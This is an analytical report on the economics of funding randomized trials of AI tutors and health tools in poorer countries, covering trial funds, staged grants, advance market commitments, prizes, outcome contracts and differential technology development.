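Once a trial's result is public, anybody can use it without paying. Economists call this kind of information a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it.

Suppose an AI tutor would cost an education ministry $5 a year for each of a million pupils. If the tutor works, each pupil gains learning worth $20; otherwise, they gain nothing. The ministry thinks the tutor has a 20% chance of working, so the expected benefit is 20% of $20, or $4 a pupil. That is less than the $5 cost, so the ministry shouldn't buy the tutor untested.

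Suppose a $1 million trial would show whether the tutor works. The ministry would buy the tutor only if it worked, gaining $15 a pupil after paying for it, or $15 million in total. There is a 20% chance of that, so the trial is worth $3 million on average, or $2 million after subtracting its cost.

The trial is a much worse deal for the developer. If it earns 50 cents a pupil, a successful trial brings it $500,000. With a 20% chance of success, it would be spending $1 million for an expected return of $100,000. A ministry that knew the tutor worked would pay up to $20, but if the developer raised its price, competitors could build similar tutors, cite the same trial and charge less.

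A ministry with a million pupils ought to pay for the trial on its own. A ministry with 200,000 pupils would expect to gain only $600,000 from the result, which is less than the trial would cost. Five ministries of that size would gain $3 million between them, but each would do best if another paid for it.

Developers have even less reason to run trials if buyers don't ask for them. UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report Summary* (2023) cites a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 American states, in which only 11% had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. In the United Kingdom, 7% of education technology companies had run a randomized trial. If the ministry in the example would buy the tutor without evidence, the developer would earn $500,000 a year. A trial would cut its expected income to $100,000, because it would have an 80% chance of losing the customer,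 so the developer should refuse a trial even if a charity offers to pay for it.

### Results that go out of date

The example so far assumes that the result is useful for one year, which may be too long. CGD found that researchers plan AI trials to last 11.3 months on average, and that the leading companies release more than three generations of models in that time. Designing the trial and publishing the results take more time.

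If the tutor changes so much that the trial's result applies to only four months of use, the ministry gains a third as much from a success, or $5 million. With a 20% chance of success, the trial's expected benefit is $1 million, the same as its cost.

| How long the result stays valid | Expected gain to the ministry | Gain after paying for the trial | Developer's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
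| Four months | $1 million | $0 | $33,000 |
| One year | $3 million | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Three years | $9 million | $8 million | $300,000 |

A result can still be useful after the model changes. If a tutor taught algebra well with last year's model, it will probably teach at least as well with a better one, as long as it still makes pupils do the work. A finding that a tool failed may go out of date sooner, since a better model could fix the problem. The Turkish trial also suggests that the model isn't always what matters most, since only one of its two GPT-4 tools did clear harm.

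*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured how far evidence lags behind the technology in medicine. Of the 11,628 papers it covered from January 2023 to June 2026, only 84 were randomized controlled trials. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published. For preprints, which scientists post before peer review, the median gap was three months.

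Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that researchers could largely close the gap by choosing newer models, and they don't think slow research explains it. About 62% of the trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families that were still getting updates, trials were no further behind than other studies.

This seems too optimistic. A model that was current when a trial began may have been discontinued by the time the paper came out, so a slow trial would tend to be counted among those that supposedly chose badly. Only 22 trials tested model families that were still active, too few to rule out a real delay. A more basic problem, and one that is easier to fix, is that half of the randomized trials that named a model didn't give enough detail to identify the version the patients or doctors had used.

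The comparison group can change during a trial too. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance, nearly all of them randomized trials. The interviewees described models that changed partway through and participants in the group without AI who could easily get it elsewhere. If those participants do use AI, the trial measures how much one AI tool helps compared with whatever AI people find for themselves. A ministry may well want to know that, but it is a different question from whether AI helps.

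### Cheap tools and capped budgets

Donors' caps on evaluation budgets are a bigger obstacle when AI makes a programme cheaper. Under a 10% cap, the ministry could spend $500,000 of its $5 million programme budget on evaluation, half the cost of the trial. If a cheaper model cut the price to $1 a pupil, the cap would fall to $100,000, but the trial would still cost about $1 million.

However, a lower price also weakens the case for a trial. At $1 a pupil, the untested tutor is worth buying because its expected benefit is $4 a pupil. The trial can only save the ministry $1 million if the tutor turns out to be useless. The chance of that is 80%, so the trial is worth $800,000. Since it costs $1 million, the ministry should buy the tutor without a trial.

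That is true only if a useless tutor is harmless. If it also wastes lesson time worth $2 a pupil, the trial prevents an expected loss of $2.4 million and is easily worth the money. After the Turkish trial, a funder should not assume that a bad tutor is harmless just because it is cheap. A flat cap on evaluation does not account for this risk. It would make more sense to base the evaluation budget on how many people will use the tool and how badly it could go wrong.

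### Trials without a government

A developer can usually start sooner with a friendly charity than with a ministry. But a ministry asked to adopt the tool later will have had no part in choosing it, may use a different curriculum, and won't have budgeted for the running costs. CGD thinks governments are unlikely to adopt projects that they or local partners didn't support from the beginning.

Most economics trials have no government partner, whether or not they involve AI. AI trials have one slightly less often than other trials, a gap of about 25 trials out of roughly 740. But not having one may hurt AI projects more, because by the time a developer has persuaded a ministry, the evidence may be about an old version of the AI.

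### Pilots that never grow

Mobile health projects went through this a decade earlier. Between about 2005 and 2010, many small projects tried to show that a phone could remind patients to take their medicine or help a nurse send in a report. According to *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health*, these projects gave little thought to what a national service would need, such as technical capacity for millions of users, steady funding and a way to share data with other systems. The World Bank mapped more than 50 such pilots in Uganda alone.

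*Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) reports that when Uganda banned new pilot projects in 2012, the health ministry attached conditions: it wanted future projects to work with other systems, be sustainable, and follow its laws and data requirements.

The ministry let a few projects expand during the ban, including mTrac, which health workers use to send weekly reports on diseases and malaria drug stocks by text message. It covered about 1,000 clinics and hospitals in 28 districts by March 2012, and every government facility in all 112 districts a year later. By mid-2015 it reached about 4,400 facilities, including private ones. The initial investment was about $4.5 million, or roughly $1,000 per facility, and came mostly from foreign donors.

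mTrac had several advantages over the typical pilot. Staff used their own phones and the ministry's existing forms, and the reports went into the database that the government already used. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* finds the same features in systems that went national in South Africa and Rwanda. All three had government ownership, ran on basic phones and matched existing reporting systems. The review also finds that the evidence of health benefits gets weaker as the technology gets more sophisticated, which is discouraging for AI.

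Even a successful system needs funding every year. Uganda's ministry took on some of mTrac's running costs, but not the cost of its text messages. mTrac's reports feed into DHIS2, software that dozens of countries use. *What Does AI Do With $1 Billion for Digital Health?* (Vota, 2026) reports that the organization behind DHIS2 introduced a voluntary annual fee in May 2026 because donors had moved their money elsewhere.

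AI projects seem to be repeating the pattern. In an essay on AI in development, Fairless describes a survey of charities that run community health worker programmes. About 60% of the programmes now use an AI tool, but only one of 28 said that it was meaningfully integrated with the public health system. An update covered 44 programmes and found that researchers were rigorously evaluating only a few. A donor who saw these figures might reasonably decide not to fund another programme.

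### Grants that are too large or too small

Donors also have trouble giving grants in sizes that suit the people doing the work. *We Have Not Yet Built The Capacity to Absorb AI Philanthropy* (Vota, 2026) argues that large grants go to organizations that can absorb them. A donor with a small staff would rather vet one recipient of $10 million than 100 recipients of $100,000. The recipient of a large grant needs a legal status that the donor's lawyers recognize, accounts that the donor's auditors can read, and managers who can triple the staff in 18 months. A Kenyan charity that spends $2 million a year may do better work than an American university and still fail all these tests.

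In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave $60 million for AI forecasts of weather and crop disease, intended for 100 million small farmers in Asia and Africa. Six organizations share the money, and three of the six agreements are with American universities. Vota counts roughly $435 million in commitments to the foundation's programmes this year, and says this $60 million is the only part aimed at poorer countries.

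The same foundation does make small grants through its People-First AI Fund, which accepts groups with budgets of $500,000 to $10 million and limits each grant to 10% of the group's budget. Nearly 3,000 groups applied to the first round, about 14 for every one that got a grant. But only American groups can apply. Vota points out that this excludes a health charity in Kisumu, Kenya, that could handle $300,000 as easily as one in Cleveland. For grants of this size, the donor's rules are a bigger obstacle than the recipient's capacity.

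The available grant sizes also leave a gap around what a modest trial costs. A group with an annual budget of $2 million could get at most $200,000 from the People-First AI Fund, a fifth of the cost of the trial in the example. Anthropic's research fund has a $1 million minimum, which is half the group's annual budget. The group can join a university's trial instead, but the university usually holds the money and has more say over the research question.

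Some donors are trying to build organizations that can spend more. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) raises the question of whether the field has enough concrete plans and leaders to use the billions that may be coming. Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea for a new fund, and $10 million to $50 million or more to start one, but it will favour funds that could eventually take at least $100 million from other donors. This is a sensible way to prepare for much larger sums, but it won't do much for a team that needs a one-time $1 million.

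### Competition from bed nets

A donor who cares about health in poor countries can always fund something that already works. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for these causes in future and wants to fill good funding gaps now, while they are cheap to fill. It also notes that delivering health programmes is easier to scale up than research or advocacy, and that relying on GiveWell takes little extra staff time. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell jointly funded a single $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is more than the two main AI evaluation funds combined.

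Grants that take little staff time per dollar have an advantage. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says its research team has grown from 38 to 79 people in two years. GiveWell expects it might direct $1 billion this year, which would be nearly $13 million per researcher. A $1 million trial of an unfamiliar AI tool could easily take as long to assess as a far larger grant for mosquito nets.

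An AI health trial seeking money from Coefficient Giving has to compete with programmes that save a year of healthy life for $100 or less, the funder's current standard for health grants. At that rate, $1 million spent on a trial could otherwise have bought 10,000 healthy years. If the tool has a 20% chance of working, a success must add at least 50,000 healthy years beyond what its running costs could have bought elsewhere, and few developers could make that case today.

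But the extra money has also made it easier for new ideas to get funding. Coefficient Giving's previous standard was about $50 per year of healthy life, which would have required the same tool to produce 100,000 healthy years. GiveWell has also lowered its standard, and thinks this may lead to about $90 million in additional grants this year. As donors fund the best established programmes, the next ones they consider are less cost-effective, so a promising trial compares better. This may not last, since Coefficient Giving calls its increase a one-off and says future money depends on very volatile assets.

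### When caution is right

Some of this reluctance may be good judgement. Hanney, in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, suggests that a minister in a poor country might do best to wait a few years for open models good enough for most government uses, and to spend on data and energy in the meantime. Hanney isn't sure this is right, but points out that nobody now advising governments gains by saying it, because lenders want to lend, AI companies want customers, and consultants want to sell systems.

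The tutoring example supports this up to a point. If a free general model will teach algebra just as well within four months of the trial's end, the trial isn't worth its cost, and the special tutor probably wasn't worth building. But if the free model is three years away and the trial takes one year, a ministry that waits gives up two years of gains worth $3 million a year on average, or $5 million in total after paying for the trial.

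Using a general model doesn't remove the need to measure results. The Sierra Leone trial tested ordinary Gemini in its teaching mode, so the result was mostly about how to organize lessons around it. The clinical officers in Nairobi often didn't fully follow good advice, and they might not have fully followed better advice either. Medical researchers already work mainly with general models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that models built for biomedicine made up at most 2.6% of the models named in papers in any quarter.

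The case for waiting is therefore a strong argument against funding special software, but a much weaker one against funding research on how schools and clinics should use whatever model they have. CGD raises the related possibility that results vary more between good and bad teams delivering the same AI tool than between tools. If so, a trial that carefully records what the good teams did could stay useful long after the model is out of use.

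### Better ways of testing

Several groups have proposed changes to how AI projects are evaluated. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends testing in stages. The developer first checks that the model and the product work. Once the product is stable, the developer runs one full trial against a group without the tool, then compares each new version with the last one among existing users (A/B testing). When learning or health would take too long to measure, the developer uses an early sign that predicted the outcome in the full trial, such as how often pupils practise.

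Suppose three follow-up checks, costing $100,000 each, kept the original trial result usable for three years instead of four months. The developer would need them only if the tutor passed the first trial, so their expected cost would be $60,000. The expected net value of testing would rise from zero to about $7.9 million.

Small errors can build up when A/B test gains are added to the result of an earlier full trial. Suppose the full trial of an AI tutor finds a gain of 0.20 standard deviations and later A/B tests add 0.03, for an apparent total of 0.23. If pupils without the tutor have meanwhile started using free chatbots and gained 0.10, the tutor's real advantage is only 0.13. The A/B tests can't detect this because everyone in them uses the tutor. IDinsight therefore recommends a new full trial once the users, the product or the alternatives have changed enough, though it is hard to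 say how much is enough.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called BRIDGE, which reuses data from earlier trials to test AI models that identify high-risk patients. If the old and new models flag the same kind of patient, and doctors would treat that patient the same way, researchers can use the earlier trial's results. They then need new volunteers mainly for the patients that only the new model flags.

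In a test on breast scans, 46.6% of the patients whom the new model ranked in the riskiest 5% were also in the old model's riskiest 5%. In simulated screening trials, reusing data cut the number of new participants by the same share and saved over $2.8 million. The overlap was only 2.5% when the older model was trained to predict something else, so the method depends on both models predicting the same thing. It also requires doctors to follow the AI's recommendations, which the officers in Nairobi often didn't. It doesn't suit AI tutors very well, because two chatbots rarely give a pupil the same lesson.

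Trials can also be quicker. CGD suggests standing networks of trial sites, like those in medicine, and a public register where researchers post results before the paper is ready. But a quick trial like the one in Sierra Leone can't show whether pupils still remember their algebra a year later.

A ministry can avoid some of the delay by testing a tool while introducing it. If the tutor had a 50% chance of working, buying it untested would gain $5 million a year on average, so waiting a year for a trial would cost more than the trial itself. The ministry could instead start with half its schools, chosen by lottery, and compare the two halves before deciding about the rest. Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts like this among the solutions researchers suggested.

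Another solution is to keep a fixed copy of the model for the whole study. Kelly and colleagues also recommend this, and advise researchers to say exactly which users, tasks and version their findings cover. Fixing the version makes the result easier to interpret, but means it will be about an old model.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues would prefer trials that test a way of teaching or treating people, with rules that let researchers switch to a newer model. CGD says nobody has yet worked out good practice for this. One of its suggestions is to add a third group that gets a cheaper model, or one that runs on most phones. If both groups with AI did about equally well, the result would probably hold for other models too.

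A trial that could comfortably show that an AI tutor works would usually be far too small to show that the choice of model doesn't matter. Suppose the tutor raises scores by 0.20 standard deviations and the choice of model makes a difference of 0.05. Researchers need about 16 times as many pupils to detect an effect a quarter of the size.

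## Ways of paying for measured results

Better trial designs save money, but somebody still has to pay for the trials and for the tools that pass them. Economists distinguish push funding, which covers the cost of research before anyone knows whether it will work, from pull funding, which pays only for success. If an AI algebra tutor turns out to be useless, the funder loses its money under push funding, while under pull funding the developer does, and the developer also has to find the money for the trial up front.

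### Staged grants

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), the USAID fund that helped take the Indian remedial lessons to Zambia, gave larger grants to projects with stronger evidence. Michael Kremer founded it in 2010 with Rajiv Shah, then the head of USAID, and Maura O'Neill. According to USAID's *A Decade of Turning Bright Ideas into Global Solutions* (2021), an applicant could get up to $200,000 to pilot an idea, up to $1.5 million to test one that had done well in a pilot, and up to $15 million to expand one backed by rigorous evidence. Anyone could apply, at any time and in almost any field. In its first decade, DIV received 11,762 applications and made 252 awards worth $172 million.

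The stages limit how much a fund can lose on a bad idea. If children refuse to use a tutor, the fund loses only what it spent on the pilot. DIV also paid for trials whose results anybody could use, which developers have little reason to fund themselves. In the Center for Global Development's *Scaling Evidence-Based Policy Innovation* (2025), Kremer points out that an idea competitors can easily copy is bad for a commercial investor but good for a donor, because copying spreads it.

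Kremer and three colleagues estimated the return on DIV's first grants, which funded 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012. Nine of these reached more than a million people, and five of the nine had data good enough to put a dollar value on the benefits: road safety stickers, chlorine dispensers for drinking water, cheap glasses, a digital system for monitoring attendance, and an app for community health workers. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, the economists found that the benefits of these five through 2019 came to more than $17 for every dollar spent on the whole portfolio, up from their earlier estimate of $5.

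USAID gives two totals for the benefits of the five, $281 million and $154 million. Duflo and Kremer (2023) use the larger total. It fits a ratio of 17 much better, since the awards were worth $19.3 million according to Kremer's slides.

The estimate is cautious because it counts the other 36 innovations as worthless. But the ratio depends on how much credit DIV deserves for each success. A project that reaches a million people usually has other funders, and a good one might have found funding elsewhere. Kremer was also DIV's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations, as he disclosed in slides for the International Economic Association (2023).

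In October 2025 he presented an update, which he called very preliminary, estimating a return of about $39 per dollar. He assumed that the benefits grow by 5% a year until 2030 and then stop, so the estimate includes benefits that haven't happened yet. He left out school deworming in India, which reached far more people than DIV's other projects but expanded through other parts of USAID. The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applies the same method to another staged fund and estimates a return of about $5 per dollar, from five of 38 innovations.

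If one project in eight succeeds on this scale, as in DIV's early portfolio, a fund needs to back many projects. One that backs eight, like Project AI Evidence in its first round, has about a one-in-three chance of having no big success. For a fund that backs 40, the chance is below 1%.

Many small grants are also affordable. DIV's early pilots, which cost less than $100,000 each, and its grants for tests both reached about eight people per dollar. Its one large grant for expansion cost $7.4 million and reached 2.2 million people, or 0.3 per dollar. A single large grant is little evidence, and reaching people isn't the same as helping them, but the figures weaken the common complaint that pilots never grow. Projects were more likely to grow if they cost little per person, involved an academic researcher and used an existing distribution network. Most AI tutors cost little per person, but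 they have an existing distribution network only if a ministry or a large charity adopts them.

DIV closed in early 2025 after the Trump administration ordered USAID to stop work, according to Devex. Its former leaders relaunched it in February 2026 as an independent charity, the DIV Fund. The fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026) says donors had given $20 million for projects that lost their USAID grants and $28 million to spend over four years. The $28 million comes to $7 million a year, compared with the $30 million that Congress set aside for DIV in 2021. The largest grants have shrunk too. The fund's *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works* lists limits of $200,000 for a pilot, $500,000 for a test and $1.5 million for expansion.

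The new fund has opened its first call for applications, and developers of AI tools for poorer countries can apply if their tool could reach at least a million people. Getting a tool adopted after the test is the hard part. At $5 a pupil, $1.5 million pays for one year of an AI tutor for 300,000 pupils, and then a government has to take over. The Center for Global Development says critics sometimes faulted the old DIV for struggling to get its successful projects adopted, even though it could turn to the rest of USAID. Moving from one stage to the next also takes time, and an AI tool may change a good deal in that time.

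### Advance market commitments

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to subsidize a product that doesn't exist yet, or that poor countries can't yet buy, if it meets a specification. The promise addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. A company spends money on research and factories before it negotiates a price, and buyers can then push the price down. Companies expect this, so they invest too little. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) model the commitment as a solution to this problem and find that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion.

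The main test so far involved vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Companies signed ten-year contracts to sell the vaccine for at most $3.50 a dose, and each got a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to how much of the projected need of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020).

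Pfizer and GSK each initially promised 30 million doses a year, which earned each of them 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Each company received an extra $3.50 per dose until its share ran out, after about 64 million of the 300 million doses in its contract. The size of the share depended on how much yearly capacity the company promised. With a plain subsidy per dose, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

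More than 150 million children had received the vaccines by 2020, saving an estimated 700,000 lives, but it is disputed how much of this would have happened anyway. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the programme, say they lack a valid comparison. They instead use the rotavirus vaccine, which many of the same countries introduced at about the same time without a commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. Dividing the $1.5 billion by that figure gives about $125 per year of healthy life, not counting the ordinary price of the extra doses. That would be good value, but the estimate relies on a comparison with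 one other vaccine.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the AMC gave companies little reason to speed up research, because a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. They expanded production only as far as their contracts required, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF also says the designers set the price without good information on the companies' costs.

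Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the companies would probably have sold for less. They reply that paying slightly too much wastes some money, but offering too little could leave children without a vaccine. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of the companies refusing. That is a good defence of the price, but MSF's point about research is harder to answer, since Kremer and colleagues themselves describe the vaccine as close to completion when the programme began. The case is therefore some evidence that a commitment can speed up the supply of a nearly finished product, but not that it can get a new one invented.

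The Center for Global Development says pull funding suits problems where the funder knows what it needs but not who can best provide it. It adds that advance market commitments are still rare, although a group led by the payments company Stripe has promised $1.8 billion to buy carbon removal.

AI tools would need a different kind of commitment than vaccines, because software companies don't have to build factories to serve another million pupils. The subsidy would mainly have to cover development and the trial. In the earlier tutoring example, the developer faced a $1 million trial with a 20% chance of success, and would earn only $500,000 from the ministry if it succeeded. A promise of another $4.5 million on success would let it break even on average. The donor would pay only if the trial succeeded, so the promise would cost it $900,000 on average, slightly less than paying for the trial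 directly. A developer that privately knew its tutor was poor would also have no reason to enter. But a small developer would have to find $1 million in advance, so established companies would have the advantage, as they did with the vaccine.

The contract would have to specify the result that triggers payment, which might be a gain of at least 0.10 standard deviations on an exam that pupils take without the tutor, in a randomized trial run by outsiders. It would also have to specify what the comparison pupils may use, because a tutor that is better than no AI may be no better than a free chatbot. The results should include every pupil who was offered the tutor, since few may use it voluntarily. The contract would also need a price cap, a maximum number of pupils, and a rule for when a new version must pass another test.

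Schools may not want a tool even if it meets the specification. Kremer and colleagues recommend asking countries to pay part of the price when a product is still far from completion, to check that somebody wants it. A ministry that paid $1 of the $5 would be more likely to notice that teachers had stopped using the tutor.

Britain is trying something close to this without the promise to buy. In *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, the UK government invites up to eight companies to develop tutors and test them in schools, hoping to reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Each company gets £300,000, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government seeks collaborators for AI tutoring tools for schools*. The contracts cover only research and development, according to the procurement notice, the UK government's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. Schools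 would get the tools through a separate purchase, so a company with a good tutor will still have to win another contract.

### Prizes

A prize also pays for success, but usually as a single sum to the first team that reaches a goal. In their 2024 paper, Cuéllar and colleagues set out 18 goals for socially useful AI and propose a prize of at least $1 million for each. They want the money to come from people who made fortunes in computing, not from governments. In fields with too little research for teams to compete for a prize, they would also fund research centres for three to five years.

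They list 18 earlier prizes as evidence that prizes work. Twelve had winners, typically after three years, one was partly awarded, two ended without a winner and three were still open. The list is not a representative sample, and it shows whether somebody won, not whether the public benefited. It includes a prize for predicting how Netflix users would rate films.

One proposed prize would pay $1 million for a three-to-six-month training course that raises the pay of full-time workers who earn $30,000 a year or less by at least $15,000. At least half of the people who start the course must finish it, at least half of those who finish must get the raise in the following year, and at least 100 people must succeed. The organizers must provide pay records and a plan for training hundreds of thousands of people.

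These rules don't require a comparison group. The completion rule stops a team from reporting only its best trainees, but the team still chooses whom to admit. It could recruit immigrant engineers who are working as cleaners, many of whom would find better jobs within a year without the training. To fix this, the team could instead find 800 suitable applicants, admit 400 by lottery, and compare the two groups' pay. This would also follow Cuéllar and colleagues' recommendation elsewhere in the paper to use randomized trials for AI in high-stakes areas.

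A fixed threshold can also reward a course that raises total pay less. A team could win with 400 trainees if 200 finished and 100 of them got raises of $15,000, which would add $1.5 million a year to their pay. A course that raised the pay of all 400 by $10,000 would add $4 million a year and win nothing. The prize may also not cover the cost of the course, which would be $1.2 million at $3,000 per trainee, and the team would have to wait more than a year to find out whether it had won.

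### Grant sizes in the trial funds

The new trial funds pay in advance and ask for a convincing trial design instead of a result. This removes the developer's biggest obstacle, the cost of the trial, but each fund has its own limits on size and on who can apply.

| Fund | Size of grant | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Project AI Evidence | Up to $200,000 for a full trial, $75,000 for a pilot | Researchers in J-PAL's network |
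| DIV Fund | Up to $500,000 for a test | Any organization with a project in a poorer country |
| Evidence for AI in Health, early-stage tools | Up to $1 million | Researchers studying tools that support clinical decisions |
| Anthropic's research fund | At least $1 million, mostly $5–30 million | Universities, research institutes, and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments |

Anthropic says it moved to large grants partly because it found many small ones hard to manage. It will consider a partner that runs a programme of small pilots, so a small team might get money through an intermediary. Its list of eligible applicants doesn't include companies or individuals applying on their own, so a start-up with a promising AI tutor would have to persuade a university or nonprofit to apply. Some of the trials may test products like those Anthropic sells, so it's important that outsiders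 design the trials and publish the results.

J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence* (2025) invites proposals only from researchers who already belong to its network, though they can include outside collaborators. Full proposals were due by March 2026, with results expected in May, and no grant can run past September 2027. That leaves about 16 months, which is enough for a quick trial but not for one that follows pupils for two years. J-PAL also expects each full trial to produce a paper for a leading economics journal. This should improve the quality of the research, but a ministry that simply wants to repeat an earlier trial in its own schools may have trouble finding an economist who wants to apply.

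The early-stage grants in J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP* pay for studies of how clinics use an AI tool and whether it is safe, to prepare for later research on its impact.

A $1 million trial of an algebra tutor would fit none of these funds well. A team that won the largest possible grants from both Project AI Evidence and the DIV Fund would have $700,000. Anthropic's fund could pay the whole amount, but it prefers much bigger projects, and the team would need to connect algebra to pupils' later job prospects.

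### Contracts that pay for outcomes

A government can also pay a supplier for results instead of hours worked or software delivered. The Center for Global Development suggests rewarding outcomes where an AI tool is technically possible but no company sells one. Most DIV grants similarly paid a fixed amount when a project reached an agreed milestone, such as a number of people served or an amount of income generated. Grantees had less paperwork and could change their plans, which suits software better than NIH's rules do. However, a project can serve the agreed number of people without helping any of them. The estimates of DIV's returns also don't separate the effect of paying this way from the effect of choosing good projects.

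A supplier paid by results will concentrate on whatever the contract measures. A contract that paid for practice problems solved would have rewarded the supplier of ordinary GPT-4 in the Turkish trial, although the model lowered exam scores. Paying for exam scores is safer, but the Kenyan teachers who earned bonuses for one set of exams raised scores only on those exams.

To reduce the risk of paying for misleading results, the buyer can keep the test questions secret, use an exam that the supplier didn't write, compare the pupils with others chosen by lottery, and hold back part of the payment until a test a year later. Each of these costs money or delays payment, which makes the contract harder for a small supplier to accept. A prize or an advance market commitment needs the same protections, because payment also depends on a measured result. A trial grant carries less of this risk, since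 the researcher gets the money even if the tool fails, although a disappointing result may be harder to publish.

Governments could also offer researchers free computing power, or fund focused research organizations, which are temporary nonprofit teams that work on one technical project. There seems to be no good estimate of how either has affected people's health, learning or income.

### Rewards that ignore the alternatives

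In Bryan and Lemus's model, a reward for one invention may draw researchers away from a better one. A funder who considers only the value of the invention it wants can therefore do harm, even if it measures results well.

Suppose a team could build either an algebra tutor worth $10 million to society, earning $500,000 from it, or a reading tutor worth $15 million, earning $600,000. Without a prize, the team would build the reading tutor. A $1 million prize for algebra would make the algebra tutor more profitable, so the team would build that instead and society would lose $5 million in benefits, even if the trial was perfect and nobody cheated. If the funder instead paid 10% of the measured benefit of any tutor, the team would earn $1.5 million from algebra and $2.1 million from reading, and would still build the reading tutor.

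Single-target prizes and advance market commitments are the most vulnerable to this problem. MSF's objection to the choice of pneumococcus is partly about this, since the same $1.5 billion might have led to a vaccine for a disease that had none. Kremer and colleagues also warn that companies with a product close to market have the strongest reason to lobby over which disease donors choose and over the technical specification. One of their remedies is to have several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money.

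Open funds like DIV are less exposed to this problem, because a reading tutor and an algebra tutor can both apply and reviewers compare their benefits per dollar. But that comparison depends on how accurately the benefits can be converted into dollars. Kremer and his co-authors could put a value on only five of the nine biggest successes they studied, and gains in health or income are easier to value than fairer courts. An open fund that relied heavily on such estimates would probably favour projects whose benefits are easy to value.

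The table compares the instruments for an AI tool aimed at a social problem.

| Instrument | Obstacle it removes | Proof required | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged grants | Early tests that no investor will pay for | More at each stage, up to a rigorous trial or proof of sales | Moderate: high estimated returns at two funds, mostly from a few projects and calculated by people connected to the funds |
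| Advance market commitment | Customers who can't pay, and buyers who force the price down later | A product that meets the specification | Moderate for supplying a nearly finished vaccine, none yet for AI tools |
| Prize | Little reward for reaching a neglected goal | Whatever the rules ask for, which may not include a comparison group | Weak: most of the listed prizes had winners, but their social benefit is unclear |
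| Trial funds | The cost of a trial | A sound design and an eligible applicant | Too early to judge for AI |
| Outcome contract | Payment for activity that helps nobody | An agreed result or milestone | Weak: DIV used milestones, but nobody has isolated their effect |
| Public computing | A shortage of chips | An approved research plan | No good estimate of effects on people |

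## What a shift in funding would mean for the order in which technologies arrive

Funding can also change the order in which technologies arrive. If people had developed vaccines before European ships crossed the Atlantic, far fewer people in the Americas might have died of smallpox. Differential technology development is the attempt to make technologies that reduce risk arrive before technologies that increase it. A tool can raise exam scores or improve health without helping risk-reducing technologies arrive first.

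### From siege defence to d/acc

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes an early case from China's Warring States period. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states and taught cities how to resist a siege.

The modern version comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Bostrom thought governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent countries and too little surveillance. But he thought they could influence how fast technologies develop, and possibly in what order. He therefore wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, diagnostic tests and protective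 gear while delaying biological weapons.

The term "beneficial" is broad enough to include an algebra tutor. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes a narrower principle, which is to look for cases where one technology reduces the risk from another and try to influence when each arrives. The approach is modelled on climate policy, in which governments have sped up low-emission energy to limit the harm from fossil fuels. It is meant to complement other ways of governing technology. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but keeps its substance.

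Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four kinds. The table adds examples.

| Kind | What it does | Energy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does steady harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power | A model that can help a beginner make a dangerous virus |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology to make it less harmful | Carbon capture | Training that keeps a model from deceiving its users |
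| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Sea walls | Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | A narrow tool without a general model's dangerous abilities |

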